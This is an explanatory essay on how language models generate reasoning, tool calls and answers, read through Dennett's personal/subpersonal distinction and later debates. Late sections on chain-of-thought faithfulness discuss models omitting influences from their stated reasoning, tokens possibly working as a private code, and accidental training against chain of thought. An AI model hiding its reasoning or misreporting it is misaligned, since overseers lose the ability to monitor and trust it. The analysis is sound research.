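# Where a language model's reasoning ends and its mechanisms begin

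## How a language model produces its reasoning, tool calls and answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program is good at predicting what comes next across an enormous body of writing. Then they train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since late 2024, the leading models have tended to write out their working before they answer, and many also use other software along the way, such as a search engine or a calculator. This written working, called the chain of thought, often looks much like a person thinking aloud, but the model produces it through numerical computations that nobody wrote by hand.

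There are two ways to describe what a language model does, and it is not obvious where one should stop and the other begin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a distinction for people that might help, between explaining what someone does by her thoughts and reasons (the personal level) and by the workings of her parts (the subpersonal level). Applying this distinction to a language model requires knowing what happens when the model answers a question.

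Suppose someone asks an agent, a language model connected to tools, for a country's population density. The agent writes a plan to find the population, find the area, and divide the first by the second. It searches for the population and gets 68,000,000, then searches for the area and gets 550,000 square kilometres. It sends 68,000,000 / 550,000 to a calculator, which returns 123.636. The agent then answers "about 124 people per square kilometre".

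### From text to probabilities

Before the network processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and then replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

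The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for each token number. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text into the vector at each position. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that a layer produces at one token position is called an activation, and researchers who look inside a model mostly study activations.

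In gpt-oss-120b, each vector has 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers, so the layers' outputs alone total more than 100,000 numbers per token. The model has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for any one token, because each layer sends the token through just 4 of its 128 alternative feed-forward blocks. Newer models are much bigger. DeepSeek (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token.

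After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(w))

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A token that scores 2 higher than another is about 7.4 times as probable. A forward pass is the whole computation that turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next token, before any token is chosen.

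### The generation loop

To get a word, ordinary software outside the network draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the network runs again over the longer text. If x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, the next one comes from the distribution

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

and the loop goes round until a token comes up that means "stop". In practice the software stores the results for earlier positions instead of computing them again each time. That saves a great deal of work, but in a standard model of this kind it adds no information: anyone with the text and the parameters could compute the stored numbers afresh.

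A long chain of thought therefore takes many forward passes. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model averaged over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each of those tokens could influence every later one.

The chain of thought, tool calls and the answer hardly differ in how the model produces them. In the format that gpt-oss uses, which OpenAI documents for developers, special marker tokens divide the stream into messages. Each message from the model is labeled "analysis" for chain of thought, "commentary" for most calls to outside functions, or "final" for text meant for the user. The markers have numbers in the vocabulary, like any other token, and the model samples them in the same way. When the model goes from working on the density question to answering it, it generates a marker that closes one message and a few more tokens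 that open another labeled "final". The parameters and the sampling rule stay the same. A tool call is another message, addressed to a named tool and ending with a marker that means "call".

A language model doesn't have one component that thinks and another that talks, so its architecture doesn't contain a boundary between reasoning and mechanism. Training may still have shaped the network to compute rather differently depending on whether text is labeled as reasoning, a tool call or an answer. Testing this requires examining the network's activations, because the format alone isn't evidence of how the network computes.

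The "thinking" a user sees often differs from the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, which may contain harmful content or private instructions. In OpenAI's own products, a second model reviews the reasoning and writes the summary.

### What the harness does

To search the web or use a calculator, the model in the example has to write a request as text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, then acts on that request. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this relation as an equation: agentic language model = language model + harness.

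*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles the text that the model will receive: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer the harness is running on, and the user's request. It then sends this text to the model to continue. If the continuation contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message for the user.

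In the density example, generation stopped four times, once for each search, once for the calculator and once at the end. The network did no computation for this user while the calculator divided. It then ran again on text that included the result, 123.636, labeled as a tool's output.

The harness also controls what text the model receives. Between tool calls, it passes back the chain of thought so far, because otherwise the model would have the number the tool returned but not the plan for using it. OpenAI's guidance for gpt-oss is to drop the old chain of thought from later turns once the model has given its final answer. If the user then asks a follow-up question, the text still contains the answer of 124 but not the plan behind it. When a conversation exceeds the model's context limit, Codex goes further and replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

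### How developers train a model to reason

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, as described above. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to pretrain V4-Pro. A pretrained model can already imitate written reasoning, which is plentiful on the internet. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of problems, software scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, connects the rise of this method to computers' ability to check many answers automatically. For example, software can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, so nobody has to collect human opinions about it.

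The clearest public example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek (2025) trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each question the model generated 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer, and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

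Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, all 16 have the tags in order, and a right answer is worth 1. The format reward is then the same for every attempt and cancels. The correctness rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. Each attempt gets a single value of A for its entire length, so if a muddled derivation happens to arrive at the right answer, training reinforces the derivation as much as the answer.

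R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of how to reason.

That reward includes no comparison between the chain of thought and what the layers computed. Adding one would be hard, since someone would first have to know what the layers computed. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) mathematically defines the pure case, in which the reward depends only on the final token of the run. Under such a rule, a chain of thought gets the same score whether it is an accurate record, a useful scratchpad that leaves things out, or padding, as long as the final token is right.

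When a problem needs more steps than one forward pass can manage, writing the steps down helps, and training on outcomes will favour doing so. The written reasoning may then be a good record of how the model reached its answer, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the final answer came to depend less on the written reasoning than it had before. Giving the model a small set of good worked examples beforehand largely prevented this, so the weakness seems to come from using the outcome reward alone rather than from reasoning models as such.

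Some training also scores the reasoning itself, either deliberately or by accident. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language and used a second model to score the whole response, including the reasoning, for safety. Both affect how the reasoning reads, but neither checks it against the model's activations. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of its model Claude Mythos.

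### Probes, steering and patching

If a model's text isn't guaranteed to show how the model produced it, we can also examine its activations. Three methods for doing this are common.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as whether the text so far is about a large or small country. If the probe succeeds, the information is probably there, but it may play no part in producing the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, you could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

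Millière and Buckner argue that researchers have to intervene to learn what the model uses. In steering, researchers shift the activations in a chosen direction during a forward pass and see how the behaviour changes. A strong push can produce activations that would never occur in normal use, so researchers need to interpret dramatic effects with some care.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into the same place in another. A researcher could repeat the density example with a country of 300,000 square kilometres, then copy the activations at the area figure from that run into the original one. If the model now writes 300,000 in its calculator call, the copied activations carried the figure that the call depended on.

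### What happened in the example

With the machinery in place, it is possible to go back to the run and write down what took place.

1. The model produced the sentences of a plan, which mention a population, an area and a division.
2. It went from planning to searching. It is natural to call this a decision to search, though all the text shows of it is the tokens that open a message to the search tool.
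3. It wrote three tool calls, two for the search engine and one with the expression 68,000,000 / 550,000.
4. The calculator did the division, in a separate program that uses none of the model's parameters.
5. At every step, software drew one token from the probabilities on offer. Another draw might have given "roughly 124" in place of "about 124".
6. In every forward pass, each layer produced activations at each new position. Somewhere in there 123.636 became 124. The plan doesn't mention rounding, and the calculator didn't do it.

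Which of these items are the system's reasoning, and which are the mechanism that makes it possible? The first item looks most clearly like reasoning, and a single layer's arithmetic looks like mechanism. The decision to search and the unwritten rounding are harder to classify.

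## Dennett's two levels and the tests drawn from them

Dennett drew his distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), a book about how everyday talk of minds relates to the science of brains. His main example was pain. A woman touches a hot stove and snatches her hand away because it hurts. If we ask how she knows that it hurts, or that the pain is in her hand and not her foot, the only answer is that she just knows. The philosopher Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, quotes the passage in which Dennett concludes that once you have said that the woman is in pain, that she knows where, and that this made her react, you have said all you can in the vocabulary we use for persons.

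Anyone who wants a further explanation has to turn to what Dennett called the sub-personal level, the brain and the events in the nervous system. A physiologist can trace the route from the nerve fibres that carry signals in from the skin to those that carry signals out to the muscles, but won't find pain anywhere along it. Dennett wrote that in moving to the nerves "we abandon the subject matter of pains as well". In 1969 he thought that the word "pain" doesn't name a thing at all, much as "sake" doesn't name a thing when we say someone acted for her sister's sake. So he didn't mean that pain is some extra, non-physical thing that physiologists miss.

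Dennett's personal level includes sensations as well as explanations that cite what someone needs, wants, intends and believes. Philosophers disagree about what his distinction divides, and on some readings nobody can use it to classify processes at all. So it may not let us put the written plan of the agent that worked out a population density on the personal level and the arithmetic in the model's layers on the subpersonal level.

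### The intentional stance

Dennett introduced his better-known idea, the intentional stance, a couple of years later and for a different purpose. Taking the stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. You assume it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act on them. This works well on a chess computer. If you can see that a move throws away the queen, you can predict the computer won't make it, without knowing anything about its program. Dennett said we can predict its moves this way without taking seriously the idea that it really believes anything. He extended the stance to thermostats and alarm clocks.

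Dennett's 1969 distinction is between explanations of a person and subpersonal explanations, which deal with what goes on inside her. One can take the intentional stance towards either to explain and predict what it does. A psychologist who says the visual system "assumes" that light comes from above is taking the stance towards a part of someone, but the description is still subpersonal.

Hornsby thinks Dennett's later idea, the intentional stance, undermines his earlier distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels. If "believes" applies to a woman in just the sense in which it applies to a thermostat, then there is nothing special about explaining persons, and the two levels differ only as wholes and parts. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, is less worried. She points out that Dennett kept changing his view of what beliefs are. In 1969 he held that the words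 for them referred to nothing, in the 1980s that beliefs were useful fictions, and by 1991 that they were complex dispositions to behave. One can keep the distinction between kinds of explanation and leave open what beliefs are. This seems right, and it means that success with the intentional stance shows little more than that treating something as an agent helps to predict it. The thing may still be a clock or only a part of an agent.

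### Explaining by reasons

On the autonomy view, Hornsby and John McDowell read Dennett as separating two sorts of explanation, neither of which can replace the other. Suppose a woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. This explains her action by showing that it made sense, given what she thought and where she wanted to go. McDowell, quoted by Drayson, says that explanations by belief and desire show things to be as they rationally ought to be, or close to it. A law of nature only describes what happens, and a nerve cell isn't being rational when it fires.

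Hornsby contrasts persons with gases. The gas laws describe how a gas's pressure changes when you heat it, and a lower-level account, the motion of the molecules, explains why those laws hold. She denies that a lower-level account could do the same for persons, because once we are talking about nerve cells, we are no longer talking about anyone whose action could make sense.

Hornsby's main argument starts from Descartes, who held that the soul moves the body by pushing on a gland in the middle of the brain. When someone raises a hand, the soul presumably wants the hand to go up, since nobody wants anything about the gland. But the soul can move only the gland directly, so to move the hand it would have to know how glands affect hands, and souls know nothing about that. Hornsby then puts a bit of brain in place of the soul. It is too far from the hand to move it directly, and to move it indirectly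 it would need to know how nerves work muscles, but bits of brain don't know things. She concludes that we can find thoughts making a difference to actions only when we look at the whole person, and that the right answer to how someone moves her hand is that she just can.

This is a good argument against the idea of a small agent inside the head. It is weaker against the usual scientific picture, in which many parts of the brain each do something much simpler than trying to raise a hand. Hornsby anticipates this reply and answers that an account with no person in it still leaves out the only thing that has the power to act.

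On the autonomy view, neuroscientists still have to explain how our brains enable us to see, calculate and recognise faces. McDowell separates what enables such abilities from what they consist in. Hornsby thinks her view gives neuroscientists more freedom in how they model the brain. If brain processes don't have to repeat the steps of a person's reasoning, a network of simple units may be the right model, even if its workings barely resemble a train of thought.

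Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, argues that defenders of the separation between the two levels face a trade-off. Suppose neuroscientists find that when people reason, their neural activity follows a sequence of patterns matching the steps of a valid argument. A defender can say that this helps to make reasoning intelligible. But the more such findings explain, the more a different finding could have counted against what we believed about reasoning. A molecular biologist who wants to set aside an awkward fact from biochemistry has to show that it makes no difference to her question, and can't just say that she works at another level.

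That demand seems fair. Explanations by reasons plausibly have their own standard of success, but discoveries about mechanism could still show them to be false. If nothing that went on in the woman's head had anything to do with Westminster, then she didn't get on the bus because she thought it went there.

### Dividing an ability among parts

Many philosophers of psychology think of the subpersonal level as where scientists explain what a person can do by dividing the job among her parts. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory is a standard example. Working memory lets you hold a phone number in mind while you look for a pen. In the model, a phonological loop stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, a visuospatial sketchpad handles visual information and movement in space, and a central executive coordinates the two and picks out what is relevant. Psychologists then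 divide the loop into a store and a rehearsal process, and the sketchpad into a visual cache and an "inner scribe".

Words like "rehearse" and "pick out" normally describe people, so the model seems to explain a thinker by positing smaller thinkers, which philosophers call homunculi, who would need explaining too. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, credits the standard answer to the psychologist Fred Attneave. Homunculi are harmless if each is less clever than the person whose ability it helps to explain, and if each consists of even less clever ones, until the jobs are simple enough to describe without psychological words. Dennett gave the example of a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. She divides this into smaller tasks, such as recognising that something is a question and telling subject from predicate, and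 stops when the remaining tasks are obviously mechanical.

Drayson presents Dennett's distinction as having defended this method from the start. Dänzer (2023) corrects this history in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, noting that in 1969 Dennett firmly rejected talk of homunculi, or little agents in the brain, although he allowed that brain events could carry content. By 1978 he had come to accept such talk.

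The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised another objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They hold that it makes no sense to say that a brain or a part of one thinks, decides or believes, because these words apply only to the whole living animal. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy: giving a part a description that fits only the whole, like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Their objection is about what words mean, so it would apply even to very simple homunculi.

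Dennett replied in 2007 that it is a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He thought the likeness was close enough to justify stretching the ordinary words to cover these processes. Drayson notes that even Wittgenstein, whom critics of this practice often cite, allowed such words for a living human being and for whatever behaves like one.

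Dennett's reply improves the argument by basing it on evidence rather than grammar, but each case then needs its own evidence. A neuron that "prefers" vertical lines fires more when it gets them, but it doesn't accept horizontal ones to get something else it wants more. Hornsby makes a weaker claim, that the parts only behave as if they believed or decided. Her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wants a capital letter after every full stop, though it believes nothing. On either view, a description of the part doesn't automatically apply to the whole, so if a circuit "guesses" where an edge is, it doesn't follow that the person guessed.

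Decomposition also explains only some things. The working-memory model helps explain how someone can hold a phone number in her head and why she may lose it if she has to talk at the same time, but it doesn't explain why she is ringing her sister.

### What the distinction sorts

Drayson calls an explanation horizontal if it cites the events that led up to something, such as explaining a broken window by saying that someone threw a stone at it. An explanation is vertical if it accounts for a thing's features by its components, such as explaining the way glass shatters by its molecular structure. In her view, a personal explanation is a horizontal one that cites the mental states of a whole person. A subpersonal explanation is a vertical one that accounts for a person's abilities by ascribing simpler psychological abilities to that person's parts.

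So the distinction applies to explanations, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the states and processes they mention. Someone who thinks a belief is a certain computational state can explain what a woman did by her belief, explain how she was able to do it by her computational states, and be talking about the same state both times. Asking whether the state itself is personal or subpersonal would then be like asking whether Venus is really the morning star or really the evening star.

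Dänzer agrees that the distinction applies to what we say about the mind, but thinks that Drayson's definition misclassifies some explanations. For example, Paul can reliably pick out flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and what they look like. This explanation is about Paul and what he knows, so it should count as personal, but it doesn't seem to cite earlier events. There are subpersonal counterexamples too. One theory of communication explains how a hearer's mind works out what a speaker said through processes in several specialised subsystems. That explanation is horizontal because each process leads to the next, but it is plainly about the hearer's parts.

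Dänzer's own definition starts from single statements. A statement is at the personal level if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and at the subpersonal level if it is transparently about her parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that anyone who fully understands the statement can easily tell it is about these things. For example, "Paul believes that snow is white" is personal, while "Paul's visual module computes a sketch of his surroundings" is subpersonal. A statement that some internal representation realises Paul's belief is partly personal and partly subpersonal.

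The word "transparently" keeps the definition neutral about whether statements about Paul's beliefs are, on analysis, statements about his internal organisation. Some philosophers think so. Even if they are right, this isn't obvious to everyone who understands the statements, so "Paul believes that snow is white" stays at the personal level.

Dänzer's definition has some odd results. It classifies "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as subpersonal, which Dänzer accepts to keep the definition simple. A bigger drawback is that the distinction now marks only a difference in subject matter and leaves open how facts about Paul's beliefs depend on facts about his brain. Dänzer admits that this role is modest but sees an advantage in it, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can then use the same terms.

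For a process such as the rounding that the agent never wrote down, we can ask which descriptions are true and whether any of them describes the whole system. But if Drayson and Dänzer are right, it is a mistake to ask which level the process itself is on.

### The interface problem

Having two kinds of explanation raises the question of how they relate. José Luis Bermúdez called this the interface problem in his *Philosophy of Psychology* (2005) and distinguished several answers. Autonomists hold that the two kinds are independent. Functionalists hope to match the things everyday explanations mention, such as beliefs, with working parts that science describes. On a co-evolutionary model, each kind of explanation may change the other as both develop.

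Drayson thinks only the functionalists are discussing Dennett's distinction. In her view, Hornsby and McDowell use his terms for Wilfrid Sellars's older contrast between a space of reasons and a space of causes. A paper for a 2026 conference, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, defends the pluralist reply that there is more than one legitimate way to relate the two levels, and that Dennett's own book contains several.

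Dennett sounds like an autonomist about pain but a functionalist about reasons. He wrote that what makes something a person's real reason for acting is that the information processing that caused the action included an event with that reason as its content. For consciousness, he split the everyday word "aware" into two senses. A person is aware₁ of something if she can report it, which depends on its reaching the part of her that produces speech. She can be aware₂ of something without being able to report it. A driver deep in conversation who steers round a pothole, and couldn't have told you about it, was aware₂ of the pothole but not aware₁. Both terms describe the whole person, but whether they apply depends on how her parts work.

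This is a persuasive reading of Dennett, and it makes it hard to argue that the autonomists have simply changed the subject. It supports pluralism itself less strongly, since Dennett may have been wrong to treat pain, reasons and awareness differently. Still, there is no obvious reason why the relation between the two levels must be the same in every case. Dennett's remark about reasons also implies, as the pure autonomy view does not, that a reason someone sincerely gives wasn't her reason if it played no part in causing what she did, however sensible it makes her look.

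### Rupert's case for dropping the personal level

Rupert would give up the personal level altogether, though he doesn't deny that there are beliefs, desires or conscious states. He objects to philosophers' habit of setting scientific findings aside as "only" subpersonal when the question is about the person. He argues that this would be justified if the best scientific models separated the two levels, but that they don't. Global workspace theory, for example, explains consciousness by a workspace that broadcasts information widely through the brain. The theory places this workspace at the same level as the unconscious systems that send it information and use what it broadcasts.

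Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, also rejects the common assumption among philosophers that the personal level at least supplies the facts cognitive science has to explain, such as that people perceive and remember. Cognitive scientists build models to fit measurements, including choices, reaction times and what people say. He has found no case in which they rejected a model that fit the data better because it clashed with something philosophers already claimed to know about persons.

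In a famous 1983 experiment on voluntary movement, Benjamin Libet asked people to move a finger when they felt like it and to report when they first felt the intention. Meanwhile, he recorded the readiness potential, which *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes as a slow buildup of electrical potential at the scalp that researchers associate with preparing to move. According to *Mental Causation After Libet and Soon*, the buildup started about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention, which came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Many people concluded that the conscious intention comes too late to cause the movement.

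Rupert's own case study is a 2007 experiment in which Lau, Rogers and Passingham intervened after people had acted and changed the time at which those people felt their intention had begun. If this is possible, the felt time of an intention is at least partly a reconstruction, and brain science can hardly be required to treat it as fixed.

These results are weaker evidence against the personal level than they may seem. Some researchers now interpret the readiness potential as the accumulation of neural noise, and on that interpretation its start doesn't mark a decision that the brain has already made. The task is also poorly suited to studying reasons, because participants had a reason to move a finger at some point (the experimenter had asked them to) but no reason to choose one moment over another. The experiments do undermine the idea that people know directly when they decided.

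Rupert's wider argument is strongest against anyone who uses the personal level to exclude science. It doesn't apply to Dänzer's version of the distinction, which claims no separate domain of facts, and Rupert himself allows that people can draw as many distinctions as they like. The remaining disagreement is whether such a minimal distinction is worth drawing.

### Fast and slow reasoning

Many psychologists divide thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious, like hearing from a friend's voice that she is upset. Type 2 is slow, effortful and conscious, like working out how to split a restaurant bill. Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, proposes that the distinction is between subpersonal and personal processes. On this view, Type 2 processes are intentional actions of the whole person, like singing, and her beliefs and desires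 affect how she does them. Type 1 processes happen inside her, like the pumping of her blood.

Frankish also argues that much of slow thinking is talking to oneself. When someone silently asks herself a question, her language system interprets the imagined sentence and passes its meaning to many fast, automatic processes, one of which may produce an answer. That answer can become another imagined sentence and start the cycle again, somewhat as a language model's written steps go back in as input. On this account, slow thinking is slow because it takes many cycles of fast thinking, and it goes one step at a time because a person can rehearse only one sentence at a time.

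Drayson objects that psychologists normally give subpersonal explanations of both fast and slow thinking. They explain fast thinking by many simple processes running in parallel, and slow thinking by a sequence of operations on symbols. Both explanations describe what goes on inside a person, and we can still say that the person noticed a friend's mood or split a bill.

She is right that speed doesn't separate the levels, and Frankish's account of inner speech is itself a subpersonal explanation of slow thinking. But part of his proposal still holds. Whether someone is thinking something through on purpose is a real question about that person, and the answer can be yes even though the thinking, like singing, has a mechanism.

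### Five tests for what belongs to the whole individual

Rupert lists twelve marks that philosophers have proposed for the personal level, at which we say that the person decided or noticed something, and not only that something in her did. He suggests treating these marks as indicators rather than strict conditions. We can draw five tests from his list and from the work of Frankish and the philosopher Stephen Stich. None of the tests mentions neurons, so we can try them on a language model as well as on a human.

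1. Ordinary usage: do people normally say this of the person, or only of some part of her?
2. Awareness: is she aware of it, or can she report it?
3. Integration: does it connect with the rest of what she thinks and does?
4. Intentional control: can she start it, stop it or direct it on purpose?
5. Answerability to reasons: does it make sense to ask her to justify it?

Ordinary usage is the easiest test to apply. We say that a woman recognises her neighbour, but outside a laboratory nobody says that she detects abrupt changes in the intensity of light on her retina. However, Rupert points out that if certain cells in Joe's eye are firing, we can also correctly say that Joe is in the state of having those cells fire. Usage is probably a sign of something else that distinguishes the two levels.

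Awareness is an obvious test for separating the personal level from the subpersonal, but it excludes too much if applied as a strict requirement. It correctly counts pain as personal and the early stages of vision, which nobody can observe in herself, as subpersonal. But most people believe that oranges aren't green without ever having thought about it. English speakers also say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", though few could state the rule, and it seems wrong to conclude that only their brains know how to order adjectives.

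Integration does better here. Someone who believes that oranges aren't green won't pick one up when you ask her for a green fruit, and she can combine the belief with anything else she knows. Stich (1978) used the absence of such connections to distinguish what he called subdoxastic ("below belief") states from beliefs. Examples include the visual system's information about light intensity and the internal rules of grammar that linguists posit. These states help produce what we see and say, but we can't reason with the information in them or access it consciously.

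Stich's distinction differs from Dennett's because a theory of someone's parts may include beliefs as well as subdoxastic states. Drayson shows how confusing the two leads to mistakes. Bermúdez once argued that Jerry Fodor's computational theory of thought is about subpersonal states, that subpersonal states have no connection with conscious self-criticism, and that the theory therefore can't account for self-criticism. He uses "subpersonal" for any state in a theory of the parts when he describes Fodor's theory, but only for isolated states when he says what subpersonal states lack. Integration also comes in degrees, and Stich's examples are extreme, so they don't show how much connection a state needs to count as a belief.

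The control test, which comes from Frankish, separates what a person does from what happens in her. It is demanding because it excludes states that we readily ascribe to a person but that she doesn't decide to have, such as seeing what is in front of her or believing that it is raining when she is getting wet.

Hornsby and McDowell care most about answerability to reasons. You can ask the woman on the bus why she chose that one, and if you show her that it goes to Camden, she ought to get off. It would be absurd to ask her retina for a justification. This test differs from the test of control, because people have to answer for beliefs they never chose to form. Taken strictly, though, it excludes infants and most other animals. It also excludes pain, Dennett's original example of the personal level, which passes the awareness test, because nobody needs a justification for hurting.

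Implicit bias is harder to set aside as a special case than pain. Suppose a man sincerely holds that no race is better than another, and defends this view well. He then takes the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces into categories as quickly as they can, and his responses follow a negative racial stereotype. Is he biased, or is there merely a bias somewhere in him? The bias isn't his if a state belongs to a person only when he can find it by introspection and endorse it, but it is his under an undemanding form of the integration test, which requires only that the state guide his behaviour. Two psychologists could agree about all his responses and the processes that produced them, and still disagree about whether he is biased.

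## What the written steps contribute to the answer

Dennett remarked that a person's real reason must have helped to cause her action. This suggests that the written steps in a chain of thought are the reasoning behind an answer only if they helped produce it. Whether the steps are an honest report is a separate question. A model may depend on every line of its working and still fail to mention a hint in the prompt that influenced its answer. It may also accurately describe its method in text it didn't need to write to reach the answer.

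In the density example, the plan may have contributed very little to the answer. The two searches and the division follow almost directly from the question, so the agent might well have made the same calls without a plan. Several pages of algebra on a competition problem seem much more likely to affect the answer. Experiments support both impressions, though which cases belong to each kind is not quite what one would expect.

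### Tokens as the state of a computation

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to explain the purpose of the written steps. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. You have ten seconds to read the board and add one word, and then you forget everything that has happened since you came in and start again. You could still solve a long problem by leaving partial results for yourself. You would do some of the work in your head and write down only the results, perhaps in abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

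The network is in a similar position, because the text so far settles everything that a forward pass has to work with. Levy and colleagues write the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Starting from the user's input, a language model runs a forward pass, draws a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. Computer scientists use the word "state" for the information a process needs to continue. The chain of thought can be described as the state of a long computation, kept outside the network between forward passes. It has to contain what the next step needs, but unlike a log, it doesn't have to record what happened.

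Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which count such things as the ways of putting brackets in a product. Each number comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

With 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 already on its list, the program calculates the next number as 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. It needs the list to do this, but the list doesn't explain how it got 42, because the multiplying and adding don't appear there. Another program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only every other one. A third could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would work just as well.

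Levy and colleagues conclude that a model's written steps may leave out most of the computation, and that later forward passes may use those steps in ways that have little to do with their meaning in English. The first point is surely right. As a small example, the agent rounded 123.636 without writing that step down. The second is so far only a possibility. The program that adds 10 shows that tokens can work as a private code, but in the ordinary program a 14 on the list stands for 14. A language model learned from text in which words have their usual meanings, so the easiest way for it to keep track of an area is probably to write the area down. Levy and colleagues also raise this possibility and leave it open.

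### How much a token can carry

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) conveys at most 17 bits. For gpt-oss-120b, which has a larger vocabulary, the limit is about 17.6 bits. An activation in that model consists of 2,880 numbers, which take up 46,080 bits if each is stored in 16 bits, or about 2,600 times the limit for a token.

Neither figure measures how much information the model uses. Much of an activation may be redundant, and most tokens are easy to predict. A token that had a probability of 0.9 conveys only 0.15 bits. Still, the gap between the two figures is so wide that the token a forward pass produces can hold only a tiny part of what the network computed.

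Writing out steps lets the model do a longer calculation. In one forward pass, each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers can use only what earlier layers have produced, so 36 layers may not be enough for a problem in which every stage needs the result of the stage before. After writing n tokens, the model can have gone through as many as 36 × (n + 1) layers in sequence, or about 720,000 for a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens. Levy and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 proving that, at least for certain constructions, writing tokens lets a network of this type solve problems that it otherwise can't.

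The results that the software stores for earlier positions seem to be a problem for this argument. Later positions read them through attention, so the model seems to pass forward thousands of numbers, not just 17 bits. Levy and colleagues reply that the stored results add no information to the text. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the software always chose the most probable token, anyone could recompute the whole chain of thought from the question, so the chain would add no information either, but it would still save a great deal of work.

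At each position, a layer reads what the layer below it produced at earlier positions. In a 36-layer model, a result that first appears in layer 30 is therefore available to layers 31 to 36 further along in the text, but not to lower layers. In a standard model, it can get back to the first layer only through a token the model writes. Stored activations carry more information than tokens do, but they can pass a result only to the layers above, while the text can carry results forward for as long as the model keeps writing. Both affect the answer, and researchers can change the output by patching activations while leaving the text as it is.

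### When the words make little difference

If writing helps by giving the network more room to compute, the words themselves may be unnecessary. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained small models on two artificial problems, one of which was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models did badly when they had to answer at once, but could solve the problems after producing a row of dots. The dots contained no partial results and only gave the network more positions at which to compute. The models learned to use them only with carefully designed training.

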